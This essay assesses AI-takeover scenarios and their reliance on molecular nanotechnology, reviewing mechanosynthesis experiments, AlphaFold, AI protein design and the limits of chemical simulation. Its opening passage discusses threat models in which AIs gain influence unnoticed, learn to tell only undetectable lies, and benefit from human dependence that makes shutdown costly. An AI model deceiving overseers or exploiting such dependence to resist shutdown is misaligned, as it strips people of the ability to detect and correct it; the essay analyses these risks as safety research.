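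One reply is that people may see what is happening without recognising it as a problem. An AI that earns money and gives good advice looks like a successful product, and in Christiano's 2019 story this is how AIs gain most of their early influence. Warning signs such as failed attempts may also become rarer even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem. Carlsmith notes that if developers punish an AI for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies that they won't detect, and more capable AIs are better at predicting what people will catch. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

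People may also recognise the danger and carry on, as Carlsmith illustrates with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the problem in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a problem decades later. He admits that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to blame on someone, and so easier to act on. But cautious companies and countries would still worry about losing to reckless ones. Karnofsky compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, which usually have warning signs too. People can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

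The AIs' dependence on people is also less of a safeguard if people depend on the AIs. Switching off the systems that run hospitals, banks and armies might do enormous damage, so people would hesitate to do it even if the systems were misbehaving. This dependence is the least speculative part of the argument because it requires no new inventions, only that companies and governments keep handing over work that AIs do more cheaply or better.

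These replies show that people could have time to respond and still fail, but not that they probably would. The people who make the argument mostly accept this. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later. In the 2019 comments, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic, partly because he expects a faster takeover. A takeover that needs years and the help of millions of people can fail at many more points than one that a superintelligence finishes in a week.

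## What laboratories have achieved in building atom by atom

Experiments can settle part of the dispute between Drexler and the chemists. Making stiff machine parts atom by atom requires putting an atom in the right place, bonding it there, letting go of it, and adding another. After a machine was first shown to move a single atom, laboratories took about 35 years to do all of this reliably with carbon, and they have done it on silicon, not on diamond.

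### Xenon in 1990, silicon in 2003

In work published in 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer arranged xenon atoms into the IBM logo that impressed Yudkowsky in 1999. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a very sharp tip just above a surface and maps the surface by measuring a tiny electric current across the gap. The tip can also drag atoms around.

Spelling "IBM" with xenon atoms on a nickel surface proved that a machine can put a chosen atom in a chosen place. It showed little about building, because the letters were one atom thick, xenon hardly reacts with anything, and the atoms stuck only weakly to the nickel.

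In 2003 another team moved selected silicon atoms on a silicon surface with mechanical force alone, as titotal recounts in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. Silicon atoms have strong covalent bonds to their neighbours, so this was much closer to mechanosynthesis. But the team only rearranged an existing surface and built nothing on top of it.

The most useful results came from a hybrid method, in which a current from the tip knocks hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface and molecules from a gas then react at the bare spots. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, note that researchers have used this method to make transistors that depend on a single atom. But the gas molecules still arrive at random angles, and precise placement has worked for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

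### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to build with diamond from the start. In autumn 2000, while both were at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, they informally started what became the Nanofactory Collaboration. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries. They thought a nanofactory would require four abilities: building diamond by mechanosynthesis, assembling the parts under computer control, running millions of assembly lines at once, and designing the machinery. According to titotal, they planned to have the first three by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

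Those dates assumed $1 million to $5 million a year. The Collaboration estimated that participants gave time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007, and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. It now describes its goal of building a nanofactory in the past tense.

Nearly everyone involved worked on theory, and titotal found that every publication on the Collaboration's list was theoretical or computational. The most ambitious, a three-year study finished in 2007, examined 65 reaction sequences and nine tools for building diamond and related materials. It also covered the reactions needed to make and recharge the tools. In theory, the study fairly directly answered Smalley's complaint that the list of reliable reactions would be very short.

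titotal picked out one of the simulations to show what the work was like. A tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and tries to leave it there. The carbon bonds to the surface readily, but it is still bonded to the tool. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, it took less energy for the carbon to come away with the tool than to stay behind. One version of the tool left the pair in place in about one of five trials, and another version never did. The tools would also have ruined one another if they touched.

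A later paper argued that this analysis was too simple and reported that the better tool left the carbon behind every time. titotal found that hard to believe, but didn't know enough about the method to rule it out. The disagreement matters for the lower-bound argument because Drexler's estimate of errors from heat doesn't cover whether the tip performs the right reaction. Two attempts to calculate how often it does gave answers as far apart as 20 percent and 100 percent.

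### Ten months on diamond

Only one experimental team joined the Nanofactory Collaboration, and its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, was a sceptic. He had complained that "there has not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment" (IEEE Spectrum, *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*). Nobody had even removed a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. But he thought the proposals deserved a test, and in August 2008 the Collaboration announced that a British research council had given him £1.53 million, then about $3 million, to spend five years testing them (Nanofactory Collaboration, 2008).

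Moriarty later told titotal that after ten months on diamond, the team had "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images. Microscope tips often lose their shape. On silicon, a researcher can usually restore a tip by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. Without clear images, the team could not tell whether an atom had landed where it should, so it could not begin to test the proposed reactions.

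Moriarty's group did much better after it switched to silicon. It used mechanical force to flip pairs of silicon atoms in the surface, but this didn't add any atoms. The Foresight Institute reported that Moriarty, when asked at a 2013 conference, said he was still working on diamond with collaborators in Australia and that recent samples looked promising. However, titotal found hardly any mention of diamond mechanosynthesis in the literature after that.

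### The verdict of 2023 and what it missed

titotal, who simulates nanoscale materials for a living, concluded in September 2023 that the field was "fairly dead". "Depositing one measly dimer on a surface turned out to be too hard," he wrote, a dimer being a pair of atoms. He guessed that at the current rate of research a nanofactory was at least 60 years away, if anyone ever built one. Moriarty told him that, 33 years after the xenon letters, nobody had used scanning probes to assemble "even a rudimentary 3D structure". Researchers were still pushing and pulling atoms across surfaces, and routinely picking one up and putting it down was a much harder problem.

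titotal was careful to add that dead fields sometimes revive. In fact, this one had moved into a private company. Damian Allis, a chemist who simulates molecular tools, joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 alongside two prominent supporters of diamondoid nanotechnology, according to his biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, based in Ottawa. In a blog post about its paper *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), Allis explained that the group had stopped submitting journal articles and filed a great many patent applications instead.

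So the lack of journal papers was weak evidence that nobody was working on the problem, though it may have been decent evidence that there was little to report. Allis called the 2025 paper the group's first academic, experimental work on these tools.

### Carbon on silicon

The company then published three sets of results in about six months. Researchers rarely know how the atoms at the end of their microscope's tip are arranged, which is an old difficulty in this kind of work. The company's method addresses it by reversing the usual setup. Specially made molecules on one surface serve as both the imaging tips and the tools, while the structure grows on the flat end of the probe opposite them. In December 2025, Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon with mechanical force alone.

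In May, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then added carbon, as described in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They placed pairs of carbon atoms at prepared sites on the silicon, and put a second pair onto the first to make chains of four. In June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reported results on bare silicon and introduced a second tool that removes silicon atoms.

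| Operation | Successes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom from silicon | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Add a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
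| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom with the second tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

These results make titotal's remark about the dimer out of date, at least for silicon. They are also the best experimental evidence so far on Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. On bare silicon, the first tool left its carbon behind only slightly more than half the time, and in many of the other attempts it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. When the site was prepared in advance, the tool left the carbon in the right arrangement 93 percent of the time. Sticking is therefore a real problem, but how bad it is depends on the chemistry, as Freitas and Merkle had argued. Both men are among the 47 people who signed the May paper.

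Jones's worry about atoms shifting into new patterns was also justified. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms sometimes rearranged into a new pair, even at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Carbon was more stable, and Cowie and colleagues saw no change in their carbon pairs over days to weeks at the same temperature. The second tool also worked at 77 degrees above absolute zero (about −196 °C). None of these experiments tested whether the operations would work at room temperature.

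Moriarty's statement about three-dimensional structures is now harder to assess. This one team can now pick up and put down atoms fairly routinely. The four-carbon chain stands out above the surrounding surface in microscope images, so one could reasonably call it a rudimentary 3D structure. But it is a single short chain, and Cowie and colleagues present three-dimensional carbon structures as something their method might lead to.

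The largest carbon pattern they showed is an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms, while Freitas's artificial red blood cell would need 18 billion. The four carbon steps in the table, done one after another at the reported rates, would all succeed about 70 percent of the time. At 93 percent per step, a run of 100 steps would finish without a mistake less than once in a thousand attempts. Some mistakes can be corrected. Blue and colleagues could sometimes remove a stray silicon atom, which they call a preliminary form of error correction. On bare silicon, though, they could take only about five steps towards a chosen structure with their first tool before the results became too unpredictable.

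According to Allis's biography, the 2026 results resolve a question of feasibility. They show that a machine can make chosen covalent bonds by positioning molecules, at least for a handful of reactions, but not that it can make diamond. The tool molecules have a core based on the diamondoid adamantane, but the company hasn't yet built anything diamondoid. It is also trying to sell the technology, has filed patents on it and keeps the underlying data private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how the team identified each structure.

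### Machines that run the microscope

Moving atoms by hand takes patience, and several groups have used AI to help. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built a system that positions individual molecules by itself. A physics conference talk, *On-Surface Atom Manipulation for Simulating Quantum Many-Body States*, described another system that learned by trial and error to guide the construction of flat lattices. Chemists at the National University of Singapore combined AI with their own knowledge of reactions to make small magnetic sheets of carbon one molecule at a time, according to NUS's *AI-enabled atomic robotic probe to advance quantum material manufacturing*.

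The structures in these projects are flat because they are built to study unusual electronic and magnetic behaviour, for which a flat pattern is enough. Automation makes it practical to attempt many more operations. It doesn't by itself provide new reactions that work in three dimensions, though a system that can run thousands of trials might find some sooner.

### DNA, molecular machines and diamonds from an oven

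Chemists have made more progress by letting molecules assemble themselves. DNA suits this because its strands pair predictably, so a designer can choose sequences that fold into a planned shape. Researchers have used this technique, called DNA origami, to make spheres, cubes and tiny flasks. One team used a DNA device against tumours in mice, though titotal noted that such work was still some way from practical use in people.

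The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the designers of molecular machines, including molecular lifts, muscles and axles. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule on one side and puts it down on the other. The arm does part of what Drexler's assembler would do, but changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid drive it, rather than a mechanical push. "Nanocars" roll across surfaces on wheels made of carbon cages. The fastest in titotal's account covered 300 nanometres an hour, and at that speed would take about eight years to cross a finger. Researchers are still working out how to steer them. *Gold-Silver Tracks Steer Nanovehicles Along Defined Paths* (Jain, 2026) describes a study that kept them on a track, but only in a computer simulation.

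These machines work, many of them in a liquid at ordinary temperatures. They support Drexler's soft first stage more than the stiff machines he wanted to reach. titotal doubted that soft machines would help much in building stiff ones. A wobbly biological machine would have the same trouble keeping reactive tools from sticking to each other, and a computer-controlled microscope can already hold a tool more steadily. But the microscope can't copy itself, and self-copying is the main attraction of starting from biology.

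Researchers have also made small diamonds without placing individual atoms. The Max Planck Society's *Nanodiamonds by Molecular Design* describes how a team made flat carbon molecules of an exact size and composition, then turned them into diamonds with heat and pressure. The crystals are uniform and three to four nanometres across. This method gives chemists good control over size and composition but not over where each atom goes, so it offers no obvious way to make a gear.

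Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026) is sympathetic to Drexler and points to several of these achievements, but still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

### Was it money or physics?

Supporters have long said that mechanosynthesis failed to advance because nobody funded it. They are probably right about the years before 2008. A few theorists with donated time and equipment worth $0.2 million a year could not have run a serious experimental programme, so the absence of results from that period is little evidence against the chemistry.

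In the Nottingham experiments, by contrast, Moriarty had $3 million, good equipment and a team that went on to get results on silicon. They failed with diamond because it is hard and its surface is difficult to prepare. More money might have given the team more time, and at least one other group did image the diamond surface atom by atom, so the obstacle wasn't absolute. But it was physical, and the simulations had not predicted it.

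Sustained support from a wealthy owner and the Canadian government helped CBN Nano Technologies solve a problem that titotal had reasonably described as too hard, which counts in favour of the supporters. The US Department of Energy also funds a project that uses mechanosynthesis to sculpt microscope tips. But nine years passed between the bank-note company's purchase and the first carbon pairs, and 18 since Allis joined. The CBN team also worked on silicon, so its success doesn't yet show that better funding can overcome the difficulties with diamond.

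There is almost no experimental evidence either way on the later stages of the Collaboration's plan. Nobody has made separate machine parts by mechanosynthesis, let alone assembled them, and nobody has run even a small array of mechanosynthesis tools as a production line. The 2023 verdict was too pessimistic about the first step but still looks right about how far away the nanofactory is. titotal's estimate of 60 years is harder to defend, because he assumed that research would continue at a rate he had judged mainly from published papers.

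## What AI protein prediction and design have and have not shown

Computers became good at predicting protein shapes within a few years, whereas laboratories took decades to place their first carbon atoms. Protein folding is the step of Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario that people most often call vindicated. Yudkowsky says that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence might not be able to solve it, and that he thought it was the hardest or least likely step on the way to nanotechnology. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, accurately predicted most of the folds in a difficult test.

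He has since used this against people who doubt the other steps. He argues that anyone who says in advance that no AI could design molecular machines would, by the same reasoning, have ruled out AlphaFold 2. This is a good reply only if the remaining steps resemble the one that AI solved.

### Why folding looked impossible

The most direct way to predict a fold is to simulate it, calculating how the atoms push and pull on one another until the chain settles. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), this worked badly even for proteins of moderate size because it takes too much computing, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and nobody had accurate enough models of the forces. *Starting at Go* says it gradually became clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy without an advance on the scale of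 quantum computing. By about 2010 researchers were turning to statistics instead.

Another objection was that finding a chain's lowest-energy shape is "NP-hard" in simplified models, which means that every known method becomes hopelessly slow on the worst cases as the chain gets longer. This was never a good reason to call the problem impossible. If a chain's lowest-energy shape were that hard to find, the chain itself would probably get stuck in another shape. Cells mostly use proteins that fold reliably, so a program that only has to predict those proteins' shapes may never encounter the worst cases.

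Many specialists doubted only that success would come soon. Saplakoglu (2024), in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*, writes that some had spent their careers making slight improvements in prediction and had little reason to expect 2020 to be different. Yudkowsky was right that the people who said "never" were wrong, but those people don't seem to have represented the field.

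Yudkowsky's 2008 claim was narrower than what AlphaFold 2 achieved. He argued only that a superintelligence could predict the folds of proteins it had chosen because they were easy to predict, much as Drexler had argued in 1986 about human engineers. The objection that even these special cases were beyond a superintelligence was already out of date in 2008, because people had done something close to this. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a fold unknown in nature, made it, and found that its shape matched the design.

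### The 2020 test

The evidence for AlphaFold 2 is unusually good because it comes from a blind test. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP give research groups the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not released, or are still measuring. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports that groups have three weeks to return their predictions. The organisers choose proteins that are harder to predict than a typical new structure. Some have no detectable relatives among proteins with known structures, so groups cannot base those predictions on a similar protein.

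Jumper and colleagues report results for 87 protein domains, which are sections of a protein that fold as a unit. They measured how far the main chain was from its true position, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 percent. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.096 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best group's was 0.28. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives an average of 0.88 out of 1 on the contest's main score, across 96 targets. (Saplakoglu calls AlphaFold 2 five times better than its closest competitor, but by the size of the errors it was about three times better.)

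The system did well outside the contest too. Its median error was 0.146 nanometres on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories released after its training data ended and that had no close match in that data. It also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is.

This accuracy is enough for much of biology, but it may not be enough for molecular machinery. Drexler wants to position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, and a typical prediction error of that size could determine whether a device works.

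The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi told a reporter, "I was in shock." Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for structure prediction, and Baker received the other half for protein design. Even so, people argued over whether "solution" was the right word. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, an essay on the result, separates the contest's problem from the "myriad" others that people often call protein folding. For example, AlphaFold 2 predicts a chain's final shape, but not how the chain reaches it.

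### What the system learned from

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other species, rather than by simulating the forces involved. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other as the protein evolves, because the two still have to fit. Positions that vary together are therefore probably neighbours. The network combines many such hints into a consistent set of distances, places each amino acid in space, and then feeds the result back in several times to improve it.

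AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures from the public archive of measured ones. Laboratories had by then determined the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, each of which took months to years. Jumper's team also had an earlier version of the network predict about 350,000 more structures, and used the most reliable predictions as extra training data. The team built some knowledge of geometry and chemistry into the network. But the only step that resembles a traditional simulation, a small adjustment of the finished shape, corrected minor errors in chemical geometry without making the predictions more accurate overall.

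Yudkowsky has pointed out that AlphaFold 2 makes the sceptics look worse. In 2008 it would have been very strange to predict that ordinary machine learning would soon predict the structures of natural proteins in general, while even a superintelligence would fail on easy ones. He's right, and AlphaFold 2 also strengthens the idea that a problem can look hopeless to experts because they are attacking it the hard way. A superintelligence would presumably find more shortcuts than people do.

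But this shortcut depended on millions of related sequences produced by evolution and on structures that thousands of people had measured over decades. No comparable data exist for machines that nobody has built. The public record of adding carbon atoms by mechanosynthesis consists of several hundred attempts by one company, all on silicon. So AlphaFold 2 weakens the version of Yudkowsky's argument in which thought is the only thing missing.

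Supporters can reasonably reply that an AI might need much less data for stiff materials, which Drexler chose because they are easier to simulate than proteins. This argument is stronger for the shape of a finished gear than for the reactions that would build it. The two attempts to calculate how often a carbon-placing tool would succeed on diamond gave 20 percent and 100 percent.

*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* makes a stronger objection. Yudkowsky had argued that folding was bound to be learnable because evolution keeps finding proteins that fold, which suggests that the problem is fairly benign. The critique replies that evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to search, and kept a tiny, orderly set of sequences with a few thousand families of folds. On this view, AlphaFold 2 learned that set, nobody has solved the general problem, and any program trained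 on natural proteins must fail on other proteins.

The critique is right about the data but sets the wrong standard for an engineer building a machine, who can stay near the orderly region and doesn't need a program that handles every possible chain. That region also extends some way beyond natural proteins, since designers now routinely make working proteins that never evolved.

It is more awkward for Yudkowsky that nobody has built the machines since 2020. If folding was the hardest step, the others should have looked easier once it was solved. He has explained that AlphaFold 2 didn't solve the version of the problem that matters, because users can't enter a chemical function and get back a protein that performs it in the wet, crowded surroundings where it has to work. That describes the gap fairly, and in his story a superintelligence does the later steps anyway. But it also means that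 the scenario depends most on a different step from the one people call vindicated.

### From a shape to a job

People use "protein folding" loosely for at least five tasks: predicting a protein's shape, predicting how it moves and what it binds to, designing a protein that folds, designing one that does a new job, and designing a many-part machine that builds other things. AI does the first tasks on this list far better than the last ones.

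Predicting protein shapes with AI is now routine. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026), anyone with a computer can estimate a protein's shape without an expensive experiment. The shapes of proteins in cell membranes are still hard to predict. Sosnick (2023) listed membrane proteins among AlphaFold's successes, so presumably only some of them are difficult.

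Predicting how a protein moves is much harder than predicting its shape. The Stanford review says that it is still difficult to estimate how certain proteins change shape, and that models may need a lot more data on motion and on how drugs interact with proteins. This is a serious gap for designing machinery, because a protein motor works by cycling through shapes, and an accurate prediction of one shape isn't enough to determine whether the motor will turn.

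There has been more progress in predicting how proteins bind to each other. A later version of AlphaFold predicts how two proteins fit together, and Sosnick thinks it succeeds partly because it predicts the folding and the fit at the same time. Proteins often change shape as they bind, so a program that predicts each protein's shape separately and then fits them together can get the result wrong.

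Designing a protein that folds is in some ways easier than predicting how a natural one folds, as Drexler expected. Newer programs generate protein shapes much as image generators produce pictures, and other programs then look for an amino acid sequence that will fold into each shape. Most designs are still bundles of helices. Designs with flat sheets, in which strands have to line up side by side, are more likely to misfold or clump together.

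The best recent figures on proteins that do a new job are for binders, which attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. In July 2025 Chai-2, an AI model, designed antibodies of which 16 percent bound their targets. The Stanford review compares this with rates below 1 percent for the usual laboratory method of screening thousands or millions of candidates.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) then reported a larger trial, in which two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. People did little more than write the prompt and approve requests for network access. The models ran specialised design programs that the field already uses, and two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

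| Design work | Share of tested designs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Typical binder projects, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–15% |
| Chai-2, antibodies | 16% |
| Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% |

These rates are only roughly comparable, because the targets differ and designers had already studied most of Anthropic's targets for years. A public competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1 allows a fairer comparison. Forty percent of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7 percent of the entrants', and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning design.

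None of the 90 designs targeting maltose-binding protein clearly worked. The protein is large and flexible, and its smooth surface has few places for a binder to attach. If every design had the same independent chance of success, about 27 percent, 90 failures would practically never happen. Whatever makes a target difficult evidently affects all the designs for it. This is the weak point in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that engineers need only one of their approaches to succeed, although results for the other 14 targets show that enough attempts usually produce a success.

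Mythos Preview also failed on TNFα, a signalling protein that several important drugs block, while the generally less capable Opus 4.8 produced several binders for it. Anthropic doesn't know why. If Anthropic can't explain why a model fails on a target where a less capable one succeeds, it is hard to be confident about what a much more capable model could do easily.

A machine would be harder to design than a single binder because all of its parts have to work. If it has ten parts, and each design has an independent 35 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work on the first attempt is about 1 in 36,000. An engineer with a laboratory would test many versions of each part and keep the good ones, so the low success rate matters much less to them than to someone who needs the first order to work.

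Binding is also about the simplest job a protein can do, and speeding up a reaction, as an enzyme does, is harder. In 2008, Baker's group designed enzymes from scratch for reactions that no known natural enzyme performs, but they were slow compared with natural ones. Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft Research, said on the company's podcast in 2025 that nobody could yet ask an AI model for "a protein that does x", and that the field was a long way from it. Designers instead specify something like a shape, which they hope will produce the function.

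Anthropic's trial makes this remark look partly out of date for binding, since Claude worked from written instructions and chose where and how the proteins would bind. The trial provides much less evidence about other functions. Anthropic calls a strong binder only the first step towards a drug. Companies that make synthetic DNA now screen customers' orders, and researchers have found gaps in the screening and helped fix them.

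### An enzyme system in old data

An AI can also look for useful proteins that already exist. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced such a find on 23 September. The company's scientists had asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, ran without human input, and produced 19 reports for people to review.

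One AI agent found a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software would overlook such patterns because it only sorts sequences by features specified in advance. A human expert can notice an oddity but can't read billions of sequences.

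At the time of the announcement, nobody knew what the system does. Anthropic's scientists had found that the virus copies the repeats into separate pieces of RNA, which suggests the repeats have some use, but they had not shown that the enzyme is active. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reports that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the preliminary results don't demonstrate gene editing.

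The finding's novelty is also in dispute. Within a week, The Irish Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that the team of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a University of Copenhagen researcher, had been sharing its work with Claude, and that he said the finding matched that work. He later told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

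Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Since Mestre's research is unpublished, outsiders can't yet compare it with the discovery. If he is right, the pattern is more likely to be real but the discovery is less impressive.

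Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin was more reserved about the agents' contribution. He told CNN that such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are experienced molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed that an agent had used its own judgment about what mattered in the data, but said that turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge is still most of the work.

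The kind of discovery matters more to the nanotechnology argument than who saw the pattern first. The agents found something evolution had already made, in data people had already collected. Even with its complete DNA sequence, they couldn't tell what it was for. To design a molecular machine, an AI would have to solve the reverse problem of starting with a function and finding sequences that perform it, with no natural example to copy.

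### Drexler's reopened path

Drexler thinks AI has revived his 1981 plan to start from designed proteins. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that protein design proved possible but remarkably difficult, and that AlphaFold and the new design programs have removed this obstacle after 40 disappointing years.

He is much more restrained about what follows. He writes that the chain of developments "remains long", running from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices, and he gives no date. He also tells readers that they can largely set these prospects aside for now, because more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research point in the same direction. So the person who did most to start this line of thought now treats molecular manufacturing as secondary to AI, whereas Yudkowsky pictured a superintelligence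 developing it in a week.

Better protein design doesn't resolve the sceptics' main doubts, which were about the later generations of machines. Jones couldn't see how anyone would get from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones, and bhauth argued that enzymes lack the chemistry to build diamond. The one team that has built with carbon atoms used small, specially made molecules and a microscope, not Drexler's protein route. The recent progress toward hard machines therefore didn't depend on AlphaFold, though this doesn't show that the protein route fails.

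The early steps are also in doubt. Designers have made objects out of many protein parts. One of these, developed at Baker's institute, is a self-assembling particle that carries the active ingredient of a Covid-19 vaccine approved in South Korea in 2022. But such a particle is a container, and doesn't pick up other molecules and join them in a programmed order, as a ribosome does.

The Stanford review says that no natural cell is fully understood, and that even the simplest and most closely studied microbes need more than 70 genes whose functions nobody knows. Engineering at the scale of a cell therefore still depends on tinkering and testing. The review also predicts that researchers will soon report the first artificial cells that can grow, divide and evolve. Such a cell would be a self-replicator built by people from known chemicals. It would support Drexler's view that the soft stage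 is within reach, but not his view that this stage leads to a nanofactory.

Drexler also predicts that design "will again be the bottleneck" at each later stage, and that AI will determine how fast the work goes. If so, better AI would speed up every stage. According to the Stanford review, one bottleneck today is interpreting and testing designs, because models can already generate more of them than people can handle, and nobody can reliably tell what an entirely new sequence will do by looking at it. Anthropic's binder project fits this description, since Claude designed the proteins in sessions of one or two days, while laboratory tests of such designs still take weeks.

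## Whether fast thinking can replace slow experiments

Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario takes one week, which is too short for long laboratory tests. It works only if an AI thinks enormously faster than people and needs to test very little.

Yudkowsky (2008) assumed a millionfold speed-up over human thought. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares assume at least 10,000 times human speed on existing computer hardware. At that speed, a week contains about 190 years of thought, compared with about 19,000 at the millionfold speed-up, but 190 years is still several scientific careers. Nobody has measured either figure, since no such mind exists.

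In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a civilisation of brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results. But they think better reasoning greatly reduces how many results anyone has to wait for. People already rely more on reasoning when they can run fewer tests. Programmers test software constantly because a failed test does almost no harm, while the builders of a space probe plan for years because they may get only one launch.

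Their main historical example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. They write that eight years passed before astronomers tested it on new data by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919. Careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

The eight years make sense only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein predicted about half the correct value for how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. He corrected the figure in 1915, when he finished the theory, without any eclipse measurements to guide him. That makes it a better example than Yudkowsky and Soares realise. However, Einstein could check the theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had tracked the planet for generations, and he was looking for a single law that holds everywhere. Someone building a molecular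 machine needs to know how particular molecules behave on particular surfaces, and often nobody has made those measurements.

### Why chemists can't just simulate everything

An AI could skip an experiment if it could calculate the result. Physicists have known the equations that govern chemical bonds since the 1920s, and a computer could in principle use them to predict any reaction, but the exact calculation is far too big to carry out.

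Suppose each particle in a system has only two possible states. An exact quantum description of the system needs a separate number for every combination of states, or 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers for *n* particles. Fifty particles need about 10<sup>15</sup> numbers, and 300 need about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Because each extra particle doubles the total, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more particles. The small planetary gear in the supplement has 3,500 atoms, most of them with several electrons each.

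Chemists therefore use approximations. The most common, density functional theory, tracks the density of electrons at each point in space instead of every combination of their states. It would give exact energies if chemists knew the right formula for one part of the energy, but they don't, so they approximate that part. The computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large takes about a thousand times as long. titotal, who does this kind of work, wrote in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that high-quality simulations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer.

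Reactions slow down exponentially as the energy barrier rises, so at room temperature an error of only 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate almost fiftyfold. Predictions also depend on how researchers model the motion of the atoms. Different methods gave the conflicting success rates for the carbon-placing tool, and nobody has yet managed the experiment on diamond that could show which was right.

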